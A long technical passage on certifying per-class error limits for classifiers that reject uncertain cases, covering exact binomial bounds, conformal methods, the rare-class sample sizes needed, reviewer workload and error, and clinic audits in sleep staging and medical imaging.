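All the methods so far choose their thresholds on a validation set, but a class's error rate can be higher on later patients than on that set. This can happen because the validation set contains few cases of the class, because the search picked thresholds that did well by luck, or because the patients or the equipment have changed since.

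SCRIB is exposed to the first two problems because its search minimizes rejections, which pushes each class's observed risk up towards its target. Suppose that, with the chosen thresholds, the classifier accepts 30 N1 epochs and mislabels three. The observed risk is 10%, but if the true risk were 20%, there would be a 12% chance of seeing three or fewer errors. The search has also compared thousands of threshold combinations, so it may have found one that happens to suit these 30 epochs.

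The remedy is to fix the thresholds first and then measure the risk on a certification set, a set of labelled cases that neither the training nor the threshold search has used. A user who changes the thresholds after seeing the result needs a new certification set.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the system accepts $n$ cases of class $k$ from the certification set and mislabels $e$ of them. If the thresholds are fixed and the cases are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the class-specific risk. The upper bound $b$ on that risk solves

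$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

This is the equation from SGR with the whole of $\delta$ on the right, because the user now tests only one setting. With no errors, the sum is just $(1-b)^n$, so certifying a target $r^*$ takes at least

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-r^*)}$$

accepted cases. For a 10% target at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula gives 28.4, so the user needs 29. The table gives the number of accepted cases of one class for other targets and error counts.

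| Target | No errors | One error | Two errors | No errors, four classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 42 each |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 86 each |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 437 each |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of classes. Each of the four bounds then has a 1.25% chance of failing, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence.

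A user who only wants to claim that every class meets its target can skip the correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each class then only has to pass its own test at the full 5%, which takes 29 cases per class. If the claim is false, at least one class exceeds its target, and that class has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if any class fails, the user can't make the claim. With the correction, which takes 42 cases per class, the user can still claim that the classes that passed meet their targets.

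Planning for exactly 29 cases is risky because a system with a true risk of 5%, half the 10% target, has only a 23% chance of making no errors on them. With about 180 accepted cases, the user can allow up to 11 errors, and the same system passes about 80% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use a stricter target when searching for thresholds than when certifying them, such as 5% for the search and 10% for the certificate.

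The user also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose someone finds one error in 29 cases and labels 17 more, hoping to reach the 46 that the table requires. For a system whose true risk is just over 10%, allowing this extension raises the chance of wrongly passing from 4.7% to 7.2%.

### How many labelled cases a rare class needs

The bound counts only accepted cases of the class. If the class makes up a share $\pi_k$ of all cases and the system rejects a share $\rho_k$ of it, the user has to label about

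$$N = \frac{n}{\pi_k(1-\rho_k)}$$

cases to find $n$ accepted ones. For a class that is 1% of cases and 70% rejected, 29 accepted cases take $29/(0.01 \times 0.3)$, or about 9,700 labelled cases. Even then, chance leaves the user short almost half the time. Labelling about 12,800 gives a 95% chance of finding at least 29.

The user can collect fewer cases by finding members of the class through other means, such as a laboratory test that confirms the disease. Class-specific risk depends only on cases that truly belong to the class, so about 97 confirmed cases would supply the 29 accepted ones. The confirmed cases have to resemble those on which the system will be used. Cases from an intensive care unit, for example, may be more severe and easier to recognize than those in a general clinic.

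The X-ray data of Lin and colleagues include only 34 held-out COVID-19 images, too few for a tight bound on the risk for that class. Choosing thresholds on half of the held-out data leaves about 17 of these images for certification. If the system accepts all 17 and mislabels none, the upper bound on the risk is 16%. With one error, it is 25%.

Assuming that all 17 are accepted is optimistic, since SCRIB rejected 64% of X-ray cases overall. If it rejected COVID-19 images at that rate, about six would remain, and even if all six were labelled correctly, the upper bound on the error rate would be 39%. Using all 34 images for certification could lower the bound to 8.4%, but only if the system accepted and correctly labelled every image, and no COVID-19 images would be left for choosing the thresholds.

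### SCRIB's risk bound

SCRIB's full name promises "class-specific risk bounds", and Lin and colleagues derive one from a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding. Let $\hat{r}_k$ be the observed risk among $n_k$ accepted cases of class $k$, and $r_k$ the true risk. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the bound is

$$P(\hat{r}_k \geq r_k + \epsilon) \leq e^{-n_k D(r_k + \epsilon\,\|\,r_k)}, \qquad D(u\,\|\,v) = u\,(\ln u - \ln v) + (1-u)\,\big(\ln(1-u) - \ln(1-v)\big).$$

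The quantity $D$ is zero when two error rates are equal and grows as they move apart. A large gap between the observed and true risks is less likely when more cases are accepted.

The bound holds only for thresholds fixed before the user looks at the data. SCRIB tunes its thresholds on the validation set, so the bound does not apply to the risk observed on that set. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint's appendix and suggest using a second validation set. In the published version, they put the warning in the main text and no longer mention a "theoretical guarantee" in the abstract.

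They add that the extra set "can be very small", because the bound shrinks exponentially as $n_k$ grows. This is reasonable for a common class whose cases the system usually accepts. But $n_k$ counts only accepted cases of one class, so for a rare class the extra set may need thousands of cases.

The inequality also covers the wrong kind of mistake. It limits the chance that the observed risk is too high, which would make the system look worse than it is. A user who wants to protect patients needs to know how often the observed risk is too low. Hoeffding's theorem covers this as well:

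$$P(\hat{r}_k \leq r_k - \epsilon) \leq e^{-n_k D(r_k - \epsilon\,\|\,r_k)}.$$

With no observed errors, the right side becomes $(1-r_k)^{n_k}$, so this version also certifies a 10% target with 29 cases. With one error, it needs 56 cases, compared with 46 for the exact binomial bound, so the exact bound is the better choice for labels that are either right or wrong.

Lin and colleagues consider the bias from tuning negligible because the validation set has far more cases than SCRIB has thresholds. They report that observed risks on the validation set were very close to those on the test set. That is plausible for large classes when the two sets contain similar cases, but their results are less reassuring when the sets contain different patients.

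### Certifying by patient

The random splits put similar epochs from the same patient in both halves, so Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with each patient's data kept in one half. The table shows the average excess over the target, in percentage points, for SCRIB and LABEL, which limits miss rates.

| Dataset | LABEL, random split | LABEL, split by patient | SCRIB, random split | SCRIB, split by patient |
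|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISRUC | 4.23 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 2.54 |
| Sleep-EDF | 7.21 | 9.93 | 0.89 | 7.45 |
| ECG | 21.58 | 21.62 | 0.90 | 2.55 |

On Sleep-EDF, SCRIB's excess rose from 0.89 to 7.45 points, and its remaining advantage over LABEL could be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). Its advantage stayed significant on ISRUC and ECG. The small number of patients probably explains much of the increase. After training, Lin and colleagues had only 21 people left for Sleep-EDF and 16 for ISRUC, so each half contained about ten people or fewer. They conclude that so few patients may not provide enough data to control class-specific risk in sleep staging.

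The binomial bound has the same weakness, since it assumes independent cases. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth. If $n$ accepted epochs come from patients with $m$ epochs each, and errors within a patient have a correlation of $c$, the sample is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent epochs. With 20 accepted N1 epochs from each of 10 patients and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 epochs are worth 69. Longer recordings would help only up to a point, because 10 patients with this correlation can never be worth more than 100 independent epochs.

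A simple and safe alternative is to draw one accepted N1 epoch at random from each patient. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% then requires 29 patients with no errors. With ten patients and no errors, the lowest limit we can certify is 26%. This limit applies to the error rate averaged across patients, so a patient with two accepted N1 epochs counts as much as one with fifty.

### Conformal prediction for each class

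Limits on the miss rate are easier to certify. Conformal prediction methods turn scores into sets of labels that include the true label with a guaranteed probability. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes the class-conditional version, which sets each class's threshold using only that class's validation cases.

The method resembles LABEL's quantile rule but adds a correction for small samples. With $n$ validation cases of the class and a miss limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$-th lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding down. For the 20 N1 scores listed earlier and a 10% limit, the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.09. LABEL's uncorrected rule uses the third-lowest, 0.13.

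The $n+1$ counts the new N1 epoch along with the 20 old ones. If all 21 come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks. The set leaves out N1 only if the new score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. With the uncorrected threshold, the probability of leaving out N1 is 3/21, or 14%.

This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. However, the 9.5% is an average over many possible validation sets. A threshold chosen from a single set of 20 epochs has a 39% chance of giving a true miss rate above 10%.

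A user who wants 95% confidence in a particular threshold needs at least 29 validation cases of the class and can then use the lowest score among them. The binomial table gives the same number, but here it includes rejected cases. For a class that is 1% of the data, the user therefore has to label about 2,900 cases instead of 9,700. The user also doesn't need a separate certification set, provided they decided in advance to take the lowest score.

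The correction severely affects very small classes. At a 10% limit, a class with fewer than nine validation examples has a position of zero. No observed score is low enough to serve as the threshold, so every set must include the class. A 5% limit requires 19 examples, so 17 COVID-19 images would be too few.

If one class is in every set, the set for a case of any other class contains at least two labels unless it omits the correct one. The system then rejects nearly every case, and the only single label it can give is that of the tiny class. If two classes have fewer than nine examples each, every set contains both, so the system rejects every case.

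### Compromises for long-tailed data

Ding and colleagues looked for a compromise between one threshold for all classes and a separate one for each. They tested their methods on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a few images. All the methods in the table aimed to include the right species in 90% of sets overall.

| Method | Average labels per set | Species missed more than half the time |
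|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold on prevalence-adjusted scores | 2.57 | 180 |

The prevalence-adjusted method divides each class's score by that class's share of the training cases. Suppose a sleep-staging network gives an epoch scores of 0.60 for wake, 0.20 for N2 and 0.20 for N1, and these stages make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the training data. The adjusted scores are 1.0, 0.67 and 2.0. With a threshold of 0.8, the set is {wake, N1}, even though N2 has the same original score as N1.

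Ding and colleagues proved that, if the scores and shares are exact, this rule gives the highest average coverage across classes for a given average set size. A class's coverage is the share of its cases whose set includes that class. Users can also give important classes extra weight. When the researchers did this for 33 threatened plant species, the sets included those species more often, became slightly larger on average, and included the other species about as often as before.

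Their other method takes a weighted average of the common threshold and the class's own. Suppose the common threshold is 0.30 and a species has too few examples for a threshold of its own, so its class threshold is set to zero. With 90% of the weight on the class threshold, the average is 0.03, and a set includes the species only if the network gives it a score of at least 3%. Networks give most rare species scores close to zero, so even a threshold this small removes many labels. With 99% of the weight on the class thresholds, the average set had 7.6 labels instead of 780.

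Neither method guarantees coverage for individual classes, so either can still miss a particular species most of the time. Adjusted scores still guarantee 90% coverage overall. For averaged thresholds, Ding and colleagues could prove only 80% overall, though the measured coverage was close to 90%.

As with LABEL, a low average set size does not guarantee few rejections. The average can be 2.57 labels whether a large majority of the sets contain a single label or almost none do.

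### When the risk can rise with the threshold

Conformal methods are straightforward for miss rates because lowering a class's threshold can only add that class to more prediction sets. But class-specific risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, as the invented sleep data showed, because the group of accepted cases changes with the threshold. A method that assumes the risk moves in one direction could certify the wrong threshold.

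#### Testing each setting separately

*Learn then Test* avoids this assumption. It tests, for each candidate setting of the thresholds, the hypothesis that the true risk is above the target. If the system accepts $n$ cases and mislabels $e$ of them, the p-value is the probability of $e$ or fewer errors when the true risk equals the target. A setting passes if its p-value is low enough, regardless of the results at other settings.

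The user then has to allow for the number of settings tested, for example by dividing $\delta$ by that number. With 100 possible values for each of five thresholds, there are 10 billion combinations, but the number of error-free cases needed for a 10% target rises only from 29 to 247. The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so computation would be the limiting factor.

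The other way is to use the fixed order described earlier for overall risk, which tests each setting at the full $\delta$ but stops at the first failure. Starting with the strictest setting can then be a problem for individual classes, because it may accept too few cases of a rare class. At a threshold of 0.9, the invented system accepts only five N1 epochs. Even if all five labels were right, the p-value for a 10% target would be 0.59, so the procedure would stop at the first setting. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 cases. With limits for individual classes, the first setting in the order needs at least 29 accepted cases in every class.

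Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest using a separate part of the data to learn a good order for the tests. A user could run SCRIB on one half of the validation set with risk targets of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and rank the four resulting settings by how likely each is to pass a 10% test in every class. The user would then test the settings in that order on the other half. If several pass, the user can pick the one that rejects the fewest cases, and the guarantee still holds.

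#### Holding the accepted group fixed

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* combines a minimum acceptance rate with a maximum risk and splits the problem into two stages. The first stage selects which cases to accept, and the second sets how many labels their prediction sets contain. While the accepted group stays fixed, adding labels cannot increase the number of sets that leave out the true class, so ordinary conformal methods work in the second stage.

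In the first stage, choosing the acceptance threshold on validation data alone would treat those cases differently from new ones. The paper's exact version therefore recomputes the threshold for each new case, using the validation cases and the new case together. A faster version computes the threshold once, but it is slightly more cautious and gives a high-probability guarantee instead.

To limit errors for each class, the user would have to run the second stage separately for every class. A 10% limit requires at least nine accepted validation cases per class. The result would still differ from a limit on class-specific risk, because an accepted case can have several labels.

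#### Measuring how stable the threshold is

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a simple search can be nearly safe if its result hardly depends on any single case. The search takes the lowest threshold whose observed error meets the target. Let $K$ be the largest number of positions, in the list of sorted scores, that the threshold moves when one case is removed. For a target $\alpha$ of up to 50%, the allowance for instability is

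$$\beta = \frac{2(1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

In a test with 1,000 photographs and a 10% error target, a direct estimate of the instability was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy on accepted images was slightly below the intended 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative. This comparison is partly between different guarantees, because *Learn then Test* controls the error, with 90% confidence, for the particular threshold chosen, while the new method controls it only on average over many validation sets.

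The allowance is much larger for a small class. If the user applied the search to 17 COVID-19 images and removing one image moved the threshold by one position, $\beta$ would be $2 \times 0.9/18$, or 10 points, which uses up the entire target. Heavy rejection adds to the problem because the proof limits errors as a share of all cases, so the excess among accepted cases can be as large as $\beta$ divided by the acceptance rate. Angelopoulos states the result for accepted cases without this division. The division makes little difference if the system accepts most cases, but it more than triples the possible excess for a class that is 70% rejected.

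The result for classifiers that abstain also covers only one threshold, but in SCRIB each class's instability would depend on all the thresholds together.

#### Certifying acceptance as well as risk

A system can be certified as low-risk and still answer too rarely on a class to be useful. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) certify a maximum risk and a minimum acceptance rate together, along with a lower bound on the system's usefulness. They use one part of the data for training, another for choosing the candidate settings and a third for the certificate. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns "infeasible" instead of the least bad setting.

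Applied to each class separately, this would give the combination of an error limit and a rejection cap that SCRIB lacks. But the method needs a large sample. With $M$ candidate settings and a minimum acceptance rate of $a$, the number of labelled cases has to be at least

$$\frac{32 \ln(32M/\delta)}{a}.$$

Checking the limit for a single class requires 1,034 cases of that class, assuming one candidate setting, 95% confidence and a minimum acceptance rate of 20%. If the class is 1% of the data, the user has to label more than 100,000 cases to find that many.

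The requirement comes from the part of the proof that ensures the lower bound on the acceptance rate is at least half the true rate. For labels that are simply right or wrong, two exact binomial bounds can certify risk and acceptance with fewer cases. Suppose the certification set contains 120 cases of the class, and the system accepts 36 of them without an error. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the user can state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10% and that the system accepts at least 21% of the class. With these bounds, the user has to fix the thresholds beforehand, whereas Yu and Liu's procedure can choose among many candidates on the same data.

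### When the data change after validation

All of these certificates rely on later cases resembling those in the certification set. Class-specific risks do not depend on the mix of classes, but a new electrode, a different scanner or an older group of patients can change the scores within a class. Even a certificate based on thousands of old recordings does not protect against these changes, and Yu and Liu state that their theory does not cover them.

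*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) handles changing data by renewing the certificate. It labels a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases. The bound remains valid whenever the user stops collecting labels, so extending the sample does not raise the chance of a false pass, whereas it would with the ordinary binomial test.

Renewing a certificate for one class takes a lot of extra labeling. The technician already labels the rejected epochs, but those labels don't measure errors among the accepted ones. In the invented sleep data, a threshold of 0.7 accepts 875 epochs, of which 30 are N1. To find 29 accepted N1 epochs, a technician would have to label about 850 epochs that the system had already classified.

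If a class makes up 1% of cases and the system rejects 70% of that class, a hospital with 10,000 X-rays a year would need almost a full year of images to certify a 10% risk limit once. If a new scanner raised the risk in January, the hospital might not have enough evidence to detect the increase until December. The hospital can get a quicker warning by tracking how often the system rejects cases and how often it gives each label, which takes no expert labelling. A sudden shift in these rates cannot show whether the class-specific risk has risen, but it can signal the need to collect new labels.

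## What the limits mean for patients and reviewers

A risk limit covers only the cases that the system labels. If it rejects most N1 epochs, atrial fibrillation recordings or COVID-19 images, the results for that class depend mainly on how long human reviewers take and how often they get the same hard class wrong.

### Workload and delay

In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021) timed a technician who relabelled only the epochs on which an automatic classifier was uncertain. Over 20 nights, these epochs averaged 40% of the recording, or about 350 a night, and took 27 minutes a night to review. At that pace, the roughly 630 epochs that SCRIB rejects in an ISRUC night would take about 50 minutes, and the 380 that SGR rejects would take about 30.

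With SCRIB, a clinic that records ten patients each working day would need more than eight hours of review daily. If its technician has seven hours for review, the backlog grows by over an hour a day, and after four weeks a new recording waits more than three working days. The delay keeps growing until the clinic adds staff, has the classifier reject fewer epochs, or leaves some rejected epochs unreviewed.

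The amount of review also varies between patients. In Kang and colleagues' recordings, the technician had to review 25% of the night for healthy people but 55% for people with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The patients most in need of a diagnosis therefore needed the most review.

SCRIB rejected 80% of the heart recordings in the tests by Lin and colleagues. If it rejected every rhythm at that rate, a doctor would receive 800 of every 1,000 recordings, and about 71 of them would show atrial fibrillation. A doctor reading them in order of arrival would go through about 11 recordings to find each case. The doctor can find cases sooner by starting with the recordings whose label set includes atrial fibrillation. The same ordering would help with COVID-19, which accounts for only 1.7% of the held-out X-rays. Lin and colleagues did not measure how accurately doctors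 read the rejected recordings or images, so it is unknown how many of these referrals would end in a correct diagnosis.

### The reviewer's own errors

Let $h_k$ be the share of rejected class $k$ cases that the reviewer mislabels. After review, the share of class $k$ with a wrong label is

$$(1-\rho_k)\,r_k + \rho_k\,h_k.$$

At a threshold of 0.7, the invented system accepts 30 N1 epochs, mislabels 19 of them and sends the other 70 to a technician. Without rejection, it would have mislabelled 35 of those 70. If the technician mislabels 10% of them, total N1 errors drop from 54 to 26. If the technician mislabels half, the total stays at 54, and the clinic has paid for 70 reviews for no benefit. If nobody reviews the 70 epochs, the patient loses the 35 correct labels that the network would have given.

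Rejecting most of a hard class can therefore be the right policy. If a network labels fewer than half of N1 epochs correctly, and a technician has time to label them and gets most of them right, the technician should do it. A limit that forced the network to label more N1 epochs would then make the patient's record less accurate.

Technicians differ widely in how reliably they label N1. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), three scorers labelled the same 30 recordings. Their kappa for N1 was 0.867, far above the 0.24 from the meta-analysis described earlier. Each scorer had at least ten years' experience, and all three had trained together on the scoring rules just before the study. Agreement across all stages was lower for patients with severe sleep apnoea (0.859) than for the whole group (0.932).

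In other studies, the reviewer had little or no advantage over the algorithm. *Longitudinal, EEG-based assessment of sleep in people with epilepsy* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.49 between experts for N1 in healthy people and 0.52 for the algorithm. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, the August 2026 version of a study described earlier, used a second scorer for 31 recordings. The original scorer agreed slightly better with the network (0.59) than with the second scorer (0.54). The researchers chose 21 of these recordings because the network and the original scorer disagreed on them, which should have put the network at a disadvantage.

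Kang and colleagues tested whether review improves the result. The classifier's average kappa against the reference labels was 0.55 before review and 0.54 after the technician relabelled the uncertain epochs. Agreement fell on 7 of the 20 nights, once from 0.55 to 0.15, and without that night the average would have risen slightly. The abstract reports an average improvement of 0.28, but the results by night show that this figure comes from replacing every uncertain label with the reference label, which assumes a perfect reviewer.

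When they limited the review to clinically important distinctions, such as REM versus N3, and left out wake versus N1, the average rose to 0.64. Some of the technician's apparent errors may be honest disagreements with the reference scorer, but those would also affect the patient's report.

The uncertainty threshold also worked badly for N1. Kang and colleagues measured uncertainty in bits and sent epochs above 1 bit to the technician. For wake, correct labels averaged 0.38 bits and wrong ones 1.25, so the threshold tended to keep the correct labels. For N1, correct labels averaged 1.32 bits and wrong ones 1.11, both above the threshold, so the technician received many correct N1 labels along with the wrong ones. The classifier was weak by current standards and used only one EEG channel, so a better one might separate correct N1 labels from wrong ones.

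Reviewers are also likely to do worse on rejected epochs than on average ones. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024) flagged the epochs that a network was least sure about. In 56 people with sleep apnoea, the least certain 40% of epochs contained over 80% of the network's disagreements with the experts' majority label. In 50 other recordings, each labelled by ten experts, the flagged epochs made up about 10% of a typical night but included more than half of the epochs on which the experts were most divided. Disagreement between experts is common. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* found that groups of 6 to 12 scorers agreed unanimously on only 32% to 46% of epochs. A clinic should therefore estimate $h_k$ from rejected cases, because a technician's overall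 accuracy will overstate the review's reliability.

The reviewer can also be a second, larger model. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed the first stage of such a system in *COVER*. A small network labels the epochs it can handle and passes on the rest. With an overall target of 5%, it accepted half of all epochs in recordings of 20 people, but only 19 of the 831 N1 epochs it had labelled correctly. Song and colleagues have not yet built the second stage, so their results do not show whether the larger model would label the other 812 correctly.

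### SCRIB's reader study

A set of likely stages might help a technician with a rejected epoch. Lin and colleagues asked a neurologist who specializes in sleep medicine to rate SCRIB's sets for 50 ISRUC epochs on a scale from 1 to 5. Sets lost points for leaving out a likely stage or including unnecessary ones. The neurologist also rated sets from a single shared threshold, chosen to accept as many epochs as SCRIB. SCRIB's sets averaged 3.86, and those from the single threshold averaged 3.42 ($p = 0.01$).

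With 50 ratings for each method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points. The interval allows for chance in the choice of epochs but not in the choice of neurologist, and another neurologist might be stricter about missing stages or more tolerant of extra ones. The epochs were also not typical of a night, because Lin and colleagues picked ten per stage: the one on which the network was most certain, three on which it was very uncertain, and six at random. Ten N1 epochs are too few to tell whether SCRIB's sets are better for N1.

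The study therefore shows that one expert found SCRIB's sets somewhat more sensible. It did not test whether the sets help anyone label rejected epochs faster or more accurately. They could do harm if a technician trusts a set that leaves out the right stage. Kang and colleagues showed the technician no label for uncertain epochs. They suggest that clinicians could see the two most likely stages instead, but want more research on how this would influence clinicians' decisions.

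### What a sleep report leaves out

If nobody reviews the rejected epochs, a report based on the accepted ones will undercount N1. The recordings of 195 people in *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* contain 7,349 N1 epochs, an average of 38 per person, or 19 minutes. A threshold of 0.7 keeps 33.6% of them. Even if the system labels all of these correctly, the average report will show

$$19 \times 0.336 \approx 6 \text{ minutes}$$

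of N1, about a third of the true amount.

The error is harder to notice if the report gives percentages. The threshold removes slightly more than half of all epochs, so N1's share falls only from 3.7% of all epochs to about 2.6% of those that remain. Dividing the 6 minutes by 0.336 restores the group average but can mislead for a single patient, because the system may accept that patient's N1 epochs much more or less often. It is safer to add the technician's labels to the report or to state how many minutes have no label.

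Rejecting N1 can also delay the apparent start of sleep. Sleep latency is the time a person takes to fall asleep, usually measured to the first epoch of any sleep stage, which is often N1. If a patient enters N1 after 12 minutes and N2 after 18, a report that leaves out the N1 epochs will give a latency of 18 minutes instead of 12. *Polysomnography in Transition* points out that disagreement about N1 already makes this measure unreliable when experts score sleep.

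The same bias affects disease statistics. A hospital that counts cases of atrial fibrillation or COVID-19 only from automatic labels will undercount them if the system rejects most of them. It could also mistake a change in the rejection rate for a change in the number of patients.

### Patients who never reach a reviewer

Some patients get a wrong label because the system is overconfident. A March 2026 study of 25 conditions by Lechuga López and colleagues suggests that this can happen often with rare conditions. The study used two linked public datasets, MIMIC-IV (intensive care records) and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays). The researchers trained one model on the records, one on the X-rays and three on both, then had each model reject its least certain predictions.

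The table shows the probability that a model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, averaged over the conditions. The last column also averages over a range of rejection thresholds.

| Model | Data | No rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | records | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| ResNet-34 | X-rays | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| DrFuse | both | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MeTra | both | 0.707 | 0.661 |
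| MedFuse | both | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse, rare conditions weighted more | both | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Rejection lowered the figures for all five standard models, not only for MedFuse, the main model. The results were worse for conditions that were poorly calibrated among the patients who had them, meaning that those patients' scores were far from their outcomes. For three conditions with gaps of 12 to 13 points in MedFuse, ranking stayed stable or improved as the model rejected more cases. For four conditions with gaps between 38 and 61 points, the results were erratic, and ranking was often close to chance.

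A likely reason is that these models are least certain when a score is near 0.5. For a rare condition, most patients who have it may still score below that. An ill patient who scores 0.45 goes to a doctor, while one who scores 0.05 is labeled "absent" and gets no review. Rejection then removes the ill patients with the highest scores, and those who remain are hard to tell from healthy ones.

Rarity alone can produce a large gap, so it may account for part of the link with calibration. Rare conditions also leave fewer ill patients among the accepted cases, which makes the results less stable. In the table, results improved with rejection only when training gave rare conditions more weight, but the gains varied greatly between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. The study covers a single intensive care dataset, and no doctor reviewed the rejected cases.

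### An audit by class

Reviewers see only the rejected cases, so a clinic also has to check a sample of the accepted ones. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) shows why the clinic should group the results by both true and predicted class. In one test, classifiers built on language models labeled 245 statements as true or false, with a target accuracy of 95%. A conventional classifier accepted only statements with scores of at least 0.95. Among these, it was wrong on 11% of those it labeled "false" and 13% of those it labeled "true", but it was wrong on 60% of the statements that were actually false and 1% of those that were actually true. It also rejected about 84% of the false statements but only a third of the true ones.

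With the same language model, Schmaltz's own method accepted only 12% of the statements, all of them true, and labelled them all correctly. Its accuracy is therefore perfect by either grouping, and only the rejection rate shows that it rejected every false statement.

Another of Schmaltz's tests shows how accuracy can come to differ between classes after a system goes into use. A classifier trained on film reviews was right on at least 99% of the new reviews it accepted, for both positive and negative reviews. On social media posts, it was right on 96% of the accepted positive posts but only 57% of the accepted negative ones. Grouping the accepted posts by predicted class instead of true class hides this difference, because accuracy was then 84% for one class and 85% for the other.

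To audit sleep staging, the clinic can draw 1,000 epochs at random from recent nights and have technicians label them without seeing the system's output. The table shows what the invented system might produce at a threshold of 0.7, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Stage | True cases | Rejection rate | Class-specific risk | Labels given | Predicted-class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 600 | 2.5% (1.4–4.1) | 1.7% (0.8–3.1) | 599 | 4.0% (2.6–5.9) |
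| N2 | 300 | 13% (10–18) | 6.9% (4.2–10.7) | 261 | 7.3% (4.4–11.1) |
| N1 | 100 | 70% (60–79) | 63% (44–80) | 15 | 27% (8–55) |

These intervals treat the epochs as independent, so they should be wider if many epochs come from the same patients. A second technician should also label about 100 of the rejected epochs to show how often reviewers disagree on the cases they receive.

Published evaluations sometimes include part of such a table, which a clinic can compare with its own results. *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* (2026) reports that the system agreed with experts on 85.6% of epochs overall, 98.2% of N3 epochs and 57.9% of N1 epochs.

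Not every change in these figures calls for new thresholds:

| Figure | Choose new thresholds if | Do something else if |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | the whole interval for a class is above its cap, or reviewers can no longer keep up | the rate has dropped sharply: check at once whether the class-specific risk has risen |
| Class-specific risk | the whole interval is above the target | the interval includes the target: label more cases first |
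| Predicted-class error | the whole interval is above a limit that the clinic has set for that label | it has risen but has no limit, and class-specific risks are steady: the mix of classes has probably changed, so tell the people who act on the label |
| Case count | a class has become so common that its rejected cases exceed the reviewers' capacity | too few accepted cases remain to judge the risk: collect more of that class |

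The risk target is 10%, and even the lower end of the audit's interval for N1 is 44%, so the clinic should set new thresholds immediately. The interval for N2 just includes 10%, so the clinic should label more N2 epochs before acting on that result.

Repeated audits will also raise false alarms. A clinic that checks three rates for each of three stages every month makes 108 checks a year. If every rate were exactly at its limit, two or three intervals would fall entirely above the limit by chance. Unless patients are at immediate risk, the clinic should confirm an alarm on a second sample before it changes the thresholds, and it should certify any new thresholds on fresh data. If no thresholds meet both the N1 risk target and the rejection cap, the clinic should leave N1 to its technicians until it has a better network.
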